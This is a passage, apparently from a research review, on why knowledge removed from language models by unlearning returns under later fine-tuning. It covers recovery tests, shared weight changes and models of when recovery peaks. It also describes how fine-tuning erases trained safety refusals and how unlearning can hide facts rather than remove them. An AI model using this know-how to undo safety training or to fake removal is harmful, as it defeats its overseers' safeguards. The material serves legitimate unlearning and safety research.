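Even on questions the models had answered correctly all along, the figures were only 63 and 60 per cent, so part of the incoherence came from the unlearned models themselves. This recovery did not come from fine-tuning, though a smaller check after fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. If a multiple-choice peak includes many incoherent answers, the score could later drop without the model forgetting anything, because it had never recovered those facts.

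### Noise

Part of the noise in a score comes from the limited number of questions. If a model answers n independent questions and its true success rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is largest when p is one half, so the 95 per cent margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(1/(4n))

The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 questions, but 31 points for the ten authors in the book-title experiment. The drop from 40 to 20 per cent is smaller than that margin, but it is harder to dismiss as chance because it recurred at every level of unlearning. The same authors appear at each checkpoint, so checking which authors' titles the model gained and lost would be more informative than comparing two percentages.

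A fall in accuracy can be due to chance if the model is guessing. The smallest part of a forget set in Qian and colleagues' experiments has about 184 four-option questions. Guessing would give 25 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so they treat any accuracy up to about 35 per cent as compatible with guessing. A fall from 34 to 27 per cent on such a test would be no evidence that the model had lost any knowledge.

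More questions do not remove the noise from the training run itself. Changing the seed changes the order of the examples and the final weights. Chen and colleagues used one seed throughout, so each figure in their learning-rate table comes from a single run. The fall in RMU's recovery from 0.611 to 0.134 is probably too large for the seed to explain. For NPO, recovery was 0.259 at a rate of 0.00002 and 0.270 at 0.00005, and another seed might well reverse that order. The highest point on a noisy curve is also likely to be partly luck, which makes the later scores look like a fall.

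### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed a test that deals with several of these problems. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that a model had learned this date and then unlearned it. If the unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. In symbols,

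I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ denotes the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

Deeb and Roger use fine-tuning to estimate whether any information remains after unlearning. They collect facts that are as independent of one another as possible, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. Because the facts in T do not reveal those in V, any correct answer on V that isn't a lucky guess must come from what the model stored before this fine-tuning.

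Deeb and Roger's main experiments used Llama-3-8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They unlearned the facts as plain statements but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so the method had to suppress the facts, not just one format. They trained for six epochs at each of six learning rates and used the best result, averaged over two choices of V. With 314 test answers, the margin of error is at most 5.5 points.

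They report the result as a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

The original model has to go through the same training because training on T can itself change the score on V. It may help by giving the model practice with the question format, but it may also cause some forgetting. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three methods tested: RMU, gradient ascent with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. These figures are for versions that lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on the retain set, so damage to the model does not explain them.

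Deeb and Roger also checked the test using invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent on V after training on T, a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Training on T therefore teaches a model almost nothing about V.

For the opposite check, they built a model that was certain to still contain the birth years after unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers on the years, then froze that half and ran the unlearning on the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, and training on T brought it back to 83 per cent.

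The facts have to be independent, as an early mistake in this work shows. The first version of the birth-year data contained a few duplicate names with different years, and training on T restored the unlearned facts. After Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 per cent for the other two methods. That is close to what guessing would give, because a model that guesses still gets a quarter of the questions right. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning phase are easier to remove than facts from the original training. Sondej and colleagues avoided TOFU because of the same concern.

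A low recovery rate does not prove that a method removed the facts. If the method instead hid each fact in a different part of the model, learning the facts in T might leave those in V hidden.

### When the score falls and the ratio rises

Deeb and Roger use the best epoch, so their published recovery rates cannot show a fall over time. But anyone who saves checkpoints of both models can compute the same ratio at each one. The result can differ from the raw score, as these invented accuracies show:

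| Checkpoint | Unlearned model | Original model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Later | 45% | 50% | 0.90 |

The unlearned model's score falls by 15 points, while the original model's falls by 30 under the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning is harming knowledge of these facts whether or not the model ever unlearned them, and the unlearned model is getting closer to the original. Looking only at the unlearned model's score, we would mistake this for a decline in recovery. If the original had stayed at 80 per cent, the ratio of the unlearned model's score to the original's would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.56, and the loss would have been specific to the recovered facts.

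Real models with no suppressed knowledge do lose accuracy in this way. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the original Zephyr-7B for one epoch on data without the target facts, its accuracy on hazardous computer-security questions dropped slightly, from 44.6 to 43.0 per cent.

Overwriting and damage could each lower the original model's score, so distinguishing them still requires a utility test, even with the ratio. The ratio also does not replace the raw score, because someone who uses the later model gets 45 per cent of the answers right, whatever happened to the original.

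The ratio also gives credit for correct answers that need no stored knowledge. Subtracting the score of the retrained reference from both models corrects for this:

adjusted ratio = (unlearned − reference) ÷ (original − reference)

If the invented accuracies came from four-option questions and the reference stayed at 25 per cent, the adjusted ratio would rise from 0.64 to 0.80. When the original model's score is close to the reference's, the denominator approaches zero and small errors can change the ratio greatly, so it becomes useless in a badly damaged model.

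The reference model needs the same fine-tuning, because its score can also change. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which had not been trained on information about these authors, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly, so the questions must have contained patterns that made some answers guessable.

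### The controls for a convincing study

Repeating the book-title experiment could distinguish between the four explanations, and it would take little compute because Phi-1.5 is small. It would need three models: the unlearned one, the original that learned about all 200 authors, and a retrained reference that learned about only 190. Each would get the same fine-tuning data in the same order and at the same learning rate, with tests every few steps until well past step 60. Hu and colleagues' control, which had never learned about the authors, can't help explain the fall because it scored zero and could not go lower.

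At each checkpoint, the study would measure utility on unrelated tasks and test recall of the missing titles in several formats: an open question, a list to complete, a multiple-choice question and the probability the model assigns to the exact title. It would also test recall of books by authors the model was never meant to forget. If the model began to answer questions about those authors with imitations of the relearn set as well, the cause would be its answer style or wider damage. If it lost only the titles it had recently recovered, in every format and with no loss of utility, overwriting would be the likely explanation.

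Each run would need repeating with several seeds, and the forget set would need far more than ten authors. With 200 authors, the margin of error would be at most 7 points instead of 31.

Even a fall that passed all these checks might be a second suppression rather than a loss. Deeb and Roger's test could be rerun from the late checkpoint, training on half of the titles the model no longer gives (T) and testing on the other half (V). If training on T brought back the titles in V, but did not do so in the reference, the model had stored them all along. A further test would compare how quickly the model relearns titles it no longer gives with how quickly it learns titles it never knew.

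## Why does training on other data bring suppressed knowledge back?

A model uses the same weights for many facts, so unlearning the forget set also affects facts the model should keep. Later training on some of those other facts repairs the damage, and because it changes the same weights, it brings the suppressed facts back too. This is the shared-change hypothesis, and most explanations of the rising part of the recovery curve are versions of it. Researchers saw something similar in early neural networks, where retraining on part of an old training set also brought back the rest.

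The hypothesis would also explain why retrained reference models usually recover little or nothing from the same fine-tuning. They never underwent the change that fine-tuning would reverse.

### Shared rows in a knowledge graph

The mechanism is easiest to follow in the knowledge-graph models of *When Forgotten Facts Return*. Such a model stores a row of numbers for every entity and every relation. In one common design, TransE, a fact ranks as likely when

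row of first entity + row of relation ≈ row of second entity

Suppose a graph records that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City and that he wrote *Le Petit Sultan*. To remove the birthplace, an unlearning method might move his row until the sum for that fact no longer comes out right. This also makes the sum for the book wrong. Further training on the book will push his row back towards its old position, which will bring back the birthplace even though the new data doesn't include it.

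In tests on two public knowledge graphs, *When Forgotten Facts Return* found that recovery happened through the entity rows that deleted facts share with the new training data, and that the relation rows contributed little. On one graph, a model unlearned with an existing method regained 76 per cent of the erased knowledge, beyond what the retrained reference regained, at the worst point of the run. The paper's own method cut this to 37.5 per cent. It keeps the scores of neighbouring facts close to their old values and favours changes that later training will reverse least.

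### Overlapping updates in language models

Different facts in a language model share weights. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) estimated how much. They calculated the weight update that would make Llama-3.2-1B less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", then compared it with the updates for other facts. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

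The update for the Paris fact had a similarity of 0.84 with the update for Madrid as the capital of Spain, but about 0.1 with the updates for sodium in salt or carbon in diamond. Its similarity was 0.54 with the German version of the Paris fact and 0.16 with the Russian version. The update was therefore more similar to one for a different fact in the same sentence form than to one for the same fact in another language. These figures compare calculated updates, so they show which facts unlearning is likely to disturb but don't measure how many the model would get wrong.

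The overlap comes from the way training changes a layer of weights. The change caused by a single token is the product of two vectors: the activations entering the layer, a, and the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, g. For two tokens, the overlap between the changes is

overlap = (a₁ · a₂)(g₁ · g₂)

Sondej and Yang found that the activations just before the answer are similar for different facts. These activations mostly encode general information, such as what a capital is, so the first factor is large.

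The same overlap determines the side effects of relearning. Let L_F be the loss on the target facts and L_R the loss on the relearn set. One small step of ordinary gradient descent on the relearn set changes the loss on the target facts by about

ΔL_F ≈ −η ∇L_F · ∇L_R

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the loss on the suppressed facts falls, even though none of them is in the batch.

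Xiao and colleagues looked for shared changes in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked directions by how much the activations on the forget set vary along them. Gradient ascent mostly changed activations along the few directions with the largest variance, which many texts share. Fine-tuning then reversed much of that change, often more than 90 per cent, but reversed far less of the change along the other directions.

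### Small networks with readable weights

A direct test of the hypothesis would check whether the weights themselves move back towards their old values. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, did this in two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read the stored rules from the weights. Each network learned a logical formula such as

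(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)

The network had to output yes when all the variables in at least one clause, or bracketed group, were true. Each clause represents one piece of knowledge and appears in the first layer as a set of clearly positive weights on its variables.

Kodama and colleagues erased a clause in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. The second was to train a copy of the network to recognise the clause more strongly, then subtract the resulting weight change (a "task vector") from the original weights. The third was distillation, in which a new network with random starting weights is trained to imitate the original on data without the clause. They then fine-tuned on the other clauses only, and counted a run as recovered if the network recognised at least 80 per cent of examples of the erased clause within 60 epochs.

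| Erasure method | Recovered, clauses with separate variables | Median epochs | Recovered, clauses with shared variables | Median epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 37 | 83% | 25 |
| Task vector | 83% | 14 | 100% | 6 |
| Distillation | 0% | – | 6% | 59 |

Both halves of this result fit the hypothesis. Recovery was faster and more frequent when the clauses shared variables. It almost never happened after distillation, which builds a new set of weights instead of adding a change to the old ones. Even when the fine-tuning data included the erased clause along with the others, the distilled networks did not reach 80 per cent in time.

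To see how the weights moved, Kodama and colleagues took the weights that connect one neuron to the variables of one clause and defined two differences:

- d₀ = original weights − erased weights
- d = fine-tuned weights − erased weights

They split d into a part parallel to d₀ and a part perpendicular to it. The parallel fraction is the length of the parallel part divided by the length of d. After task-vector erasure and fine-tuning on other clauses, it averaged 0.99 to 1.00 for the erased clause. After gradient ascent it was 0.98 to 0.99, though it dropped to about 0.8 for the remaining clauses when they shared variables.

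Random drift would give much lower values, so it does not explain why the weights moved back. A random direction has an average parallel fraction of 0.42 in a clause of four variables and 0.29 in a clause of eight.

The experiment rules out random drift, but it is weaker evidence that fine-tuning reversed the particular change that erasure had made. The measure is the same whether the weights moved back towards the original or further away, so only the return of the clause itself shows that they moved back. The variables within a clause also play identical roles when no other clause uses them. Training may therefore raise or lower all of their weights by similar amounts, and almost any systematic change would then lie along the same line.

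### Same topic or same sentence form?

If recovery depends on overlapping gradients, the best relearn set need not be about the same subject as the suppressed facts. The TOFU experiment by Yoon and colleagues tested this by comparing questions about the suppressed authors with questions that ask for other authors' names. They scored the similarity in form between two sentences as

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) ÷ (length of the longer one)

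Averaged over all sentence pairs, the questions about other authors' names had a similarity of 0.4513 to the target questions, and those about the suppressed authors had a similarity of 0.2349. The second score is low, given that Lorem ipsum scored between 0.18 and 0.19 against the target questions in the BLUR experiments.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, only training on the questions about other authors brought names back, and this training also worked better after NPO and SCRUB. Training a model to write "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" in a sentence about his birthplace did not help it answer when asked who was born there.

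Yoon and colleagues then used the unlearned model to calculate the average gradient of the loss on each relearn set and on the target questions. With all three methods, the gradient for the other authors' names was much closer to the target gradient, as the formula for ΔL_F requires if the relearn set is to restore the names. The model's internal representations of the two sets of questions were also closer. But because the gradients come from the unlearned model, they describe the direction in which recovery starts, which may change later in the run.

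Their explanation for the overlap starts from the wording of the answers. An answer to a target question consists of a template ("The full name of the fictitious author born in ... is") and a keyword, the name itself. They tracked

loss ratio = average loss on template tokens ÷ average loss on keyword tokens

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means unlearning suppressed the template more than the name. This makes sense because the template recurs in many answers, so its gradients add up, while each name appears in only a few. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restores the template, and the suppressed names return with it.

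To test this, they had GPT-4o rephrase the target questions in many ways before unlearning. That reduced the similarity between the relearn set and the forget set from 0.4513 to 0.2241. The loss ratio settled near 1, and after 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on other authors' names brought back none of the suppressed names. Unlearning also took fewer steps and did less harm, with an average score on the retain set of 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rephrasing. These results strongly support a shared change, but the rephrasing altered both the sentence forms and the amount of general damage, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

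Sentence form does not explain every case. In the Harry Potter experiment, the similarity scores for passages about Harry, text about wizards and Lorem ipsum were almost equal (0.189, 0.177 and 0.182). The similar scores may explain why the three sets worked about equally well, but not why Lorem ipsum restored any knowledge at all. Perhaps unlearning had damaged something so general that training on almost any text would repair it.

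### From "Anthony" to "Mark"

Under the template explanation, a name could return in two ways. Fine-tuning could restore only the model's ability to reach the point in the sentence where the name belongs, or it could also strengthen the link to the name itself.

The artificial experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which fine-tuning restored the pair "Anthony Mark", helps separate these explanations. They argue that gradient ascent makes each token less likely without removing the associations between tokens. On 100 test lists of first names, they measured the loss on "Anthony" given the earlier names, and the loss on "Mark" given a list that ended in "Anthony".

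Unlearning raised both losses. Fine-tuning on lists that stopped at "Anthony" lowered both, although "Mark" never appeared in the relearn set. The test lists already contained "Anthony", so the second loss must have fallen because the link from one name to the next became stronger, not because the model produced "Anthony" more often.

The surrounding text also mattered. When the relearn set was Japanese text ending in "Anthony", the pair returned in only 9 per cent of tests, no more than with gibberish. Training on the trigger word alone was evidently not enough to bring the pair back. This agrees with the findings on sentence form, though it comes from one pair of names in one model.

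### The rebound force and the driving force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a more formal account. They developed it to explain why fine-tuning so easily undoes safety training, but they suggest it could also explain benign relearning.

Let S be the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. In the Al-Kuwaiti example, an acceptable answer is any that does not contain his name, so unlearning raises S and recovery lowers it. For a single prompt with a one-token answer, one step of fine-tuning changes S by about

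ΔS ≈ η · S(1 − S) · (rebound force + driving force)

The rebound force depends only on the current model. In the simplest case it is

rebound force = (1 − S) · C_name − S · C_other

Here C measures how concentrated the model's probability is within each group of answers. It is the sum of the squared probabilities, so it equals 1 if the model always gives the same answer within the group, and 1/n if the probability is spread evenly over n answers.

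Suppose S is 0.9 after unlearning and the name is the only unacceptable answer, so C_name is 1. If the model says "unknown" whenever it doesn't give the name, C_other is also 1 and the rebound force is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which pushes the model back toward the name. If it instead chooses evenly among ten invented names, C_other is 0.1 and the force is 0.1 − 0.09 = +0.01, which is close to zero. The theory therefore predicts that knowledge returns more easily when unlearning has replaced it with one stock answer.

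The driving force depends on the fine-tuning data. It is negative, and so favours recovery, if the data is more similar to answers that contain the name than to answers that do not. A kernel measures this similarity. Each of its entries is an overlap between gradients, like those in the formula for ΔL_F, and measures how much training on one token changes the model's output at another. Training on questions about other authors' names could therefore make the model more likely to produce Al-Kuwaiti's name, even if the questions do not contain it.

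The derivation assumes that the kernel is stable, meaning the relative sizes of these overlaps stay roughly the same throughout fine-tuning. This is plausible for short runs on limited data. If these relative sizes change substantially, the formula no longer applies.

To test the rebound force, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse harmful requests, using four sets of refusals that ranged from a single fixed sentence to varied answers in ten styles. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions not specifically related to safety. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their refusals faster, even at the same level of safety. The theory may also explain why, in the TOFU experiments, fine-tuning undid trained refusals faster than it undid gradient ascent.

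In a further experiment, they trained a model in one direction, reversed the training until its behaviour was back at the starting level, and measured the probability it assigned to the first set of training data. For safe answers, the average log-probability per token was −1.38 in a model that had never trained on them and −1.04 in one that had trained on them for 1,024 steps before the reversal. The weights therefore still retained some effect of the earlier training.

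Huang and colleagues describe their experiments as "consistency evidence" because nobody can measure the two forces directly in a large language model. They did not run an unlearning experiment. They also say their account does not cover methods such as RMU that alter internal representations, or knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, where the stable-kernel assumption does not hold. The account could therefore apply to TOFU's invented authors, but not to the real historical dates that models recovered in Deeb and Roger's test. Either something else explains those results, or the same mechanism also works under conditions where the theory cannot derive it.

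### Does only disruptive unlearning come back?

Sondej and Yang reported a much simpler rule. They did 50 unlearning runs on computer-security questions with Llama-3.1-8B. In each run, they recorded the model's accuracy when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 per cent, continued unlearning past that point, and then fine-tuned the resulting model on different questions from the same field. Fine-tuning reversed most of the unlearning done after the 0.1 per cent point, but it did not raise accuracy above the level recorded there.

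Sondej and Yang explain this in the same terms as the shared-change hypothesis, even though it makes recovery depend on general damage rather than on which facts resemble each other. They take damage to the retain set as a sign that unlearning has altered representations used by many texts. The relearn set uses those representations too, so training on it repairs them. If unlearning alters only what is specific to one fact, the relearn set provides no gradient that would restore it.

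In one comparison, accuracy on the suppressed questions fell during a run with circuit breaking, then abruptly rose again before unlearning had finished, because the accompanying training on the retain set had undone the earlier suppression.

The evidence for this rule is narrow. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 per cent threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held. All 50 runs used variants of their method on one model and one dataset. In each run, the disruptive part came after the part without disruption, so late unlearning might be easier to reverse for a reason other than disruption.

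Their method, CIR, finds the most common directions in the model's activations and gradients and removes them from each unlearning update. Xiao and colleagues later tested it in the same way as RMU. The table shows their results for computer-security questions, on which the original model scored 57.6 per cent. "MLP breaking" is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. MCU, Xiao and colleagues' own method, also keeps the most common directions out of the loss. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows the share of the lost accuracy that fine-tuning restored.

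| Unlearning method | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 20.7% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| MLP breaking | 13.2% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| RMU with CIR | 0.6% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 0.1% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 0.1% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

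Less disruption goes with less recovery, but accuracy still rose 17 points after the fourth method, which had raised the loss by only 0.1 per cent. Staying near the threshold therefore did not make the unlearning permanent. About 5 points of that rise may be a return to guessing rather than recovered knowledge, because accuracy started at 20.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Sondej and Yang also noticed that the correct answer was often the longest option in questions where fine-tuning raised accuracy, and a model could learn to pick the longest option without knowing the subject.

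The last two rows are the most informative because they show different recovery despite equal disruption. As a control, Xiao and colleagues replaced the 32 most common directions in MCU with 32 from the middle of the ranking or 32 random ones. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6 per cent with the most common directions removed, 36.9 per cent with the middle ones and 37.6 per cent with the random ones. These differences of five or six points are uncertain because the test covers only a fifth of an already reduced set of questions. Still, they suggest that recovery depends on which directions are removed as well as on how much general damage the removal does.

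Average loss on general text is a coarse measure of shared change. Unlearning that Paris is the capital of France could disrupt the model's knowledge of many other capitals while hardly affecting its average loss on Wikipedia text, and a relearn set full of capitals could then reverse that change. Disruption is probably a symptom of shared change, but it can be too faint to detect.

### Where the rise should stop

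The shared-change hypothesis implies that recovery reaches a ceiling once fine-tuning has reversed the shared part of the change. The ceiling should be near the original model's score, or lower if unlearning also made changes specific to individual facts. The formula by Xiao and colleagues also produces a curve that levels off. The disruption rule specifies the height of the ceiling as well, which is the accuracy at the 0.1 per cent mark.

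In the theory by Huang and colleagues, recovery stops where the forces balance. If the driving force is zero and the concentrations stay fixed, a model that had replaced the name with one stock answer would return to giving the name half the time. A model that had replaced it with ten equally likely answers would return to giving the name only 1 time in 11.

None of these accounts predicts that recovery will later fall, but this theory allows it. Data that is more similar to the acceptable answers than to the suppressed one produces a positive driving force, which could suppress the name or title again after the rebound force has faded. This may have happened in the book-title experiment, where the relearn set repeated a different title by the same author, but that is conjecture because nobody has estimated the forces there.

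Recovery may also fall more often than the published scores suggest. Sondej and Yang fine-tuned for 100 epochs, smoothed each recovery curve and reported its peak, because some runs had gone on longer than was optimal. Smoothed accuracy in those runs must have dropped after its peak.

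## How can ordinary gradient descent produce a peak?

Recovery can peak and then fall even if the data, loss and learning rate stay the same throughout fine-tuning. This happens if training undoes the suppression quickly and harms the target facts slowly. A quadratic model with two weights illustrates this, though its numbers don't describe any real language model.

### Two weights

Measure each weight as a distance from its value in the original model, so that the original weights lie at zero. Unlearning moves them to s, and the loss on the relearn set is lowest at a. Suppose that this loss is a simple bowl:

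L_R(w) = ½ Σ kᵢ(wᵢ − aᵢ)²

The curvature kᵢ controls how steeply the loss rises in direction i. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to aᵢ by 1 − ηkᵢ. After n small steps, with time measured as t = ηn, this gives approximately

wᵢ(t) = aᵢ + (sᵢ − aᵢ) exp(−kᵢt)

The original model knew the target facts, so let the loss on them be lowest at the original weights:

L_F(t) = ½ Σ wᵢ(t)²

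A low target loss means high recovery, so the peak of the recovery curve is the lowest point of L_F.

Direction 1 holds the suppression, with s = 1, a = 0 and k = 1. In the TOFU experiments it could stand for the sentence template that all the authors' names share, which unlearning weakens and the relearn set uses in every example. Direction 2 holds drift towards the new task, with s = 0, a = 1 and k = 0.05. It could stand for a habit that only the relearn set teaches, such as answering with a permitted book title. The target loss is then

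L_F(t) = ½[e^(−2t) + (1 − e^(−0.05t))²]

| Time t | Weight 1 (suppression) | Weight 2 (drift) | Target loss | Relearn-set loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| 2.6 | 0.074 | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.393 | 0.077 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.632 | 0.200 | 0.003 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

By t = 2.6 training has reversed 93 per cent of the suppression and completed only 12 per cent of the drift. After that there is almost no suppression left to reverse, and the remaining drift eventually raises the target loss back to its starting level. The relearn-set loss falls the whole time, so the peak is not visible in the training loss. Researchers describe human motor learning with a similar pair of fast and slow processes.

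The slope of the target loss is the overlap formula from the previous section in continuous form:

dL_F/dt = −∇L_F · ∇L_R = −e^(−2t) + 0.05e^(−0.05t)(1 − e^(−0.05t))

At t = 1 the first term is −0.135 and the second is only +0.002. They cancel near t = 2.6, where the two gradients are at right angles. Yoon and colleagues compared the gradients of the relearn set and the target questions in the unlearned model, before any fine-tuning. Repeating this comparison during fine-tuning would test whether drift causes the fall. If it does, the overlap between the two gradients should shrink to zero at the peak and then turn negative. With AdamW, the test would need the actual weight update in place of the relearn-set gradient.

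### Passing through the original weights

A peak can also arise in a single direction, if the relearn set pulls the weight back through its original value and out the other side. Take s = 1, a = −0.5 and k = 1. The weight is

w(t) = −0.5 + 1.5e^(−t)

It crosses zero at t = ln 3, or about 1.1, where the target loss is zero. The loss then climbs towards 0.125. This could happen if unlearning made the model less likely to give names and fine-tuning then made it more likely to give them than it had ever been, so that it began to give wrong ones.

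The original model would behave differently in the two cases if it received the same fine-tuning. In the two-weight example, the original model has no suppression to reverse and only drifts, so its target loss rises from 0.007 at t = 2.6 to 0.077 at t = 10. The unlearned model's loss is never lower than the original's, and by t = 10 the two are practically equal. The raw recovery score falls while the gap between the models closes, as in the invented accuracies used earlier to explain the recovery ratio.

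In the one-weight example, the unlearned model does better than the fine-tuned original for a while. When the unlearned model's loss reaches zero at t = 1.1, the original's weight has already moved to −0.33, giving it a loss of 0.056. A recovery ratio above 1 near the peak would therefore favour this explanation over slow drift.

### When there is no peak

If the relearn set shares the targets' optimum, then a = 0 in every direction and

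L_F(t) = ½ Σ sᵢ² e^(−2kᵢt)

Every term shrinks, so the target loss only falls. This can happen even if the relearn set doesn't contain the target facts, as long as the original weights already suit that set. The ten-epoch experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to this case. Its relearn set included the target facts, and its scores only rose.

The recovery formula by Xiao and colleagues, 1 − exp(−cσ²T), is the same exponential with k = cσ² and a = 0. It has no drift term, so it cannot produce a fall. They derive it by assuming that the relearn set shares its high-variance directions with the forget set. Reversing a change takes a number of steps proportional to 1/σ², so a direction with a tenth of the standard deviation takes a hundred times as many steps.

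Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, analyse fine-tuning on the forget set itself. They measure the "relearning convergence delay", which adds up over the whole run how far the error on the forget set is above its minimum. For gradient descent on a convex loss, with a step size of one over the largest curvature, they prove that

delay ≤ (largest curvature ÷ smallest curvature) × (starting loss − minimum loss)

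With curvatures of 1 and 0.05, the bound is 20 times the starting excess loss. The total is finite only if the error eventually reaches its minimum. In the two-weight example, the target loss settles at 0.5 instead, so the same sum would grow without limit.

If a lies between zero and s, recovery doesn't peak either. It levels off before it is complete, because weights that still hold part of the suppression can fit the relearn set.

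### What moves the peak

The next table changes one number at a time in the two-weight example.

| Change | Time of peak | Target loss at peak | Final target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| Suppression twice as strong (s₁ = 2) | 3.2 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| Relearn set's optimum half as far away (a₂ = 0.5) | 3.2 | 0.004 | 0.125 |
| Drift twice as fast (k₂ = 0.1) | 2.1 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
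| Suppression as slow to reverse as the drift (k₁ = 0.05) | 13.9 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Stronger suppression delays the peak and makes it slightly lower. The delay is small because training reverses the suppression exponentially. By t = 10, the target loss is 0.077 whether s₁ is 1 or 2. This is compatible with the book-title experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which heavier unlearning made recovery harder but the success rate dropped after 40 steps at every level of unlearning. A small delay would be hard to see with so few checkpoints.

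Stronger suppression also leaves more to regain. *When Forgotten Facts Return* tests this on knowledge graphs by stopping three unlearning methods at three depths of forgetting. In one design, the share of erased knowledge recovered beyond the retrained reference was 59, 50 and 15 percentage points higher at the deepest level than at the shallowest. The 15-point increase was for KAU, the paper's own method.

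The last row of the table suggests that the direction of the suppression matters more than its size. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) unlearns a tenth of a dataset and then fine-tunes on a tenth of that forget set. With RMU, recovery was less sharp for the version that had moved the model's activations further from their original values, and the paper suggests that a larger shift takes more training to undo. In the quadratic model, however, a larger shift would delay recovery only slightly if it lay in a fast direction.

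**Learning rate.** Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so doubling the rate should halve the number of steps to the peak without changing the peak's height. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, tripling the learning rate hardly changed the highest excess recovery, which went from 0.0470 to 0.0462 for the GraphDPO method and from 0.0247 to 0.0249 for KAU. These figures are in mean reciprocal rank, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the correct answer ranks closer to the top.

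The same rule may help explain why the two TOFU experiments disagree. Recovery in the book-title experiment began to drop after 40 steps, at t = 0.008. The runs on authors' names used half the learning rate and ended at t = 0.0047. They would have needed 80 steps to reach 0.008. The relearn sets also differ, which could explain the disagreement instead, so this is only a reason to extend the runs.

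Chen and colleagues varied both the learning rate and the number of epochs, so their results provide a stricter test. The table compares their RMU scores for runs in which the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs is the same.

| Rate × epochs | Several epochs at 0.00001 | One epoch at a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.649 (2 epochs) | 0.611 |
| 0.00005 | 0.936 (5 epochs) | 0.358 |
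| 0.0001 | 0.999 (10 epochs) | 0.134 |

The rule works well in the first row and fails badly in the other two. The exponential formula requires small steps. In plain gradient descent, each step overshoots the optimum if ηk is greater than 1, and ends further from it than the last if ηk is greater than 2. AdamW does not have exactly these limits, but the drop in utility at the higher rates also suggests that the steps were too large.

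Changing the relearn set can change every k and every a. If the data do not constrain direction 1 at all, k₁ is zero and the suppression stays in place however long training lasts. The secret string in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* may be an example. Its probability stayed below 0.0026 for all 50 steps of fine-tuning on background text about the same subject.

The recovery curves for two relearn sets can also cross if one set reverses the suppression faster but has its optimum further from the original weights. This could explain why general biology text overtook closely related passages after the second step in the WMDP experiment, though nobody has measured the curvatures. After a very long run, the target loss in the two-weight example depends only on a. Recovery measured at the endpoint would then reflect the relearn set more than the unlearning method.

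### The tangent-kernel analysis of knowledge graphs

*When Forgotten Facts Return* contains a more detailed analysis of the same kind. It uses the tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one fact changes the score of another. For facts i and j it is the product of their score gradients, K_ij = φᵢ · φⱼ. In a knowledge-graph model this is zero unless the facts share an entity or a relation, so researchers can calculate it exactly. The predicted change in the weights during later training is

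Δθ = −Φᵀ(K + σI)⁻¹r

The equation describes the repair of shared rows from the previous section. Φ is a matrix of the score gradients φ for the facts in the new training data, and I is the identity matrix. The list r contains the amount by which unlearning worsened each of those facts' scores, with zero for any it did not worsen. The constant σ represents the length of training and equals 1/(ηT) for T steps of gradient descent.

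In a simplified version, where r also counts improvements, the share of the unlearning change that survives in a direction with curvature λ is

(1 − ηλ)^T ≤ σ/(λ + σ)

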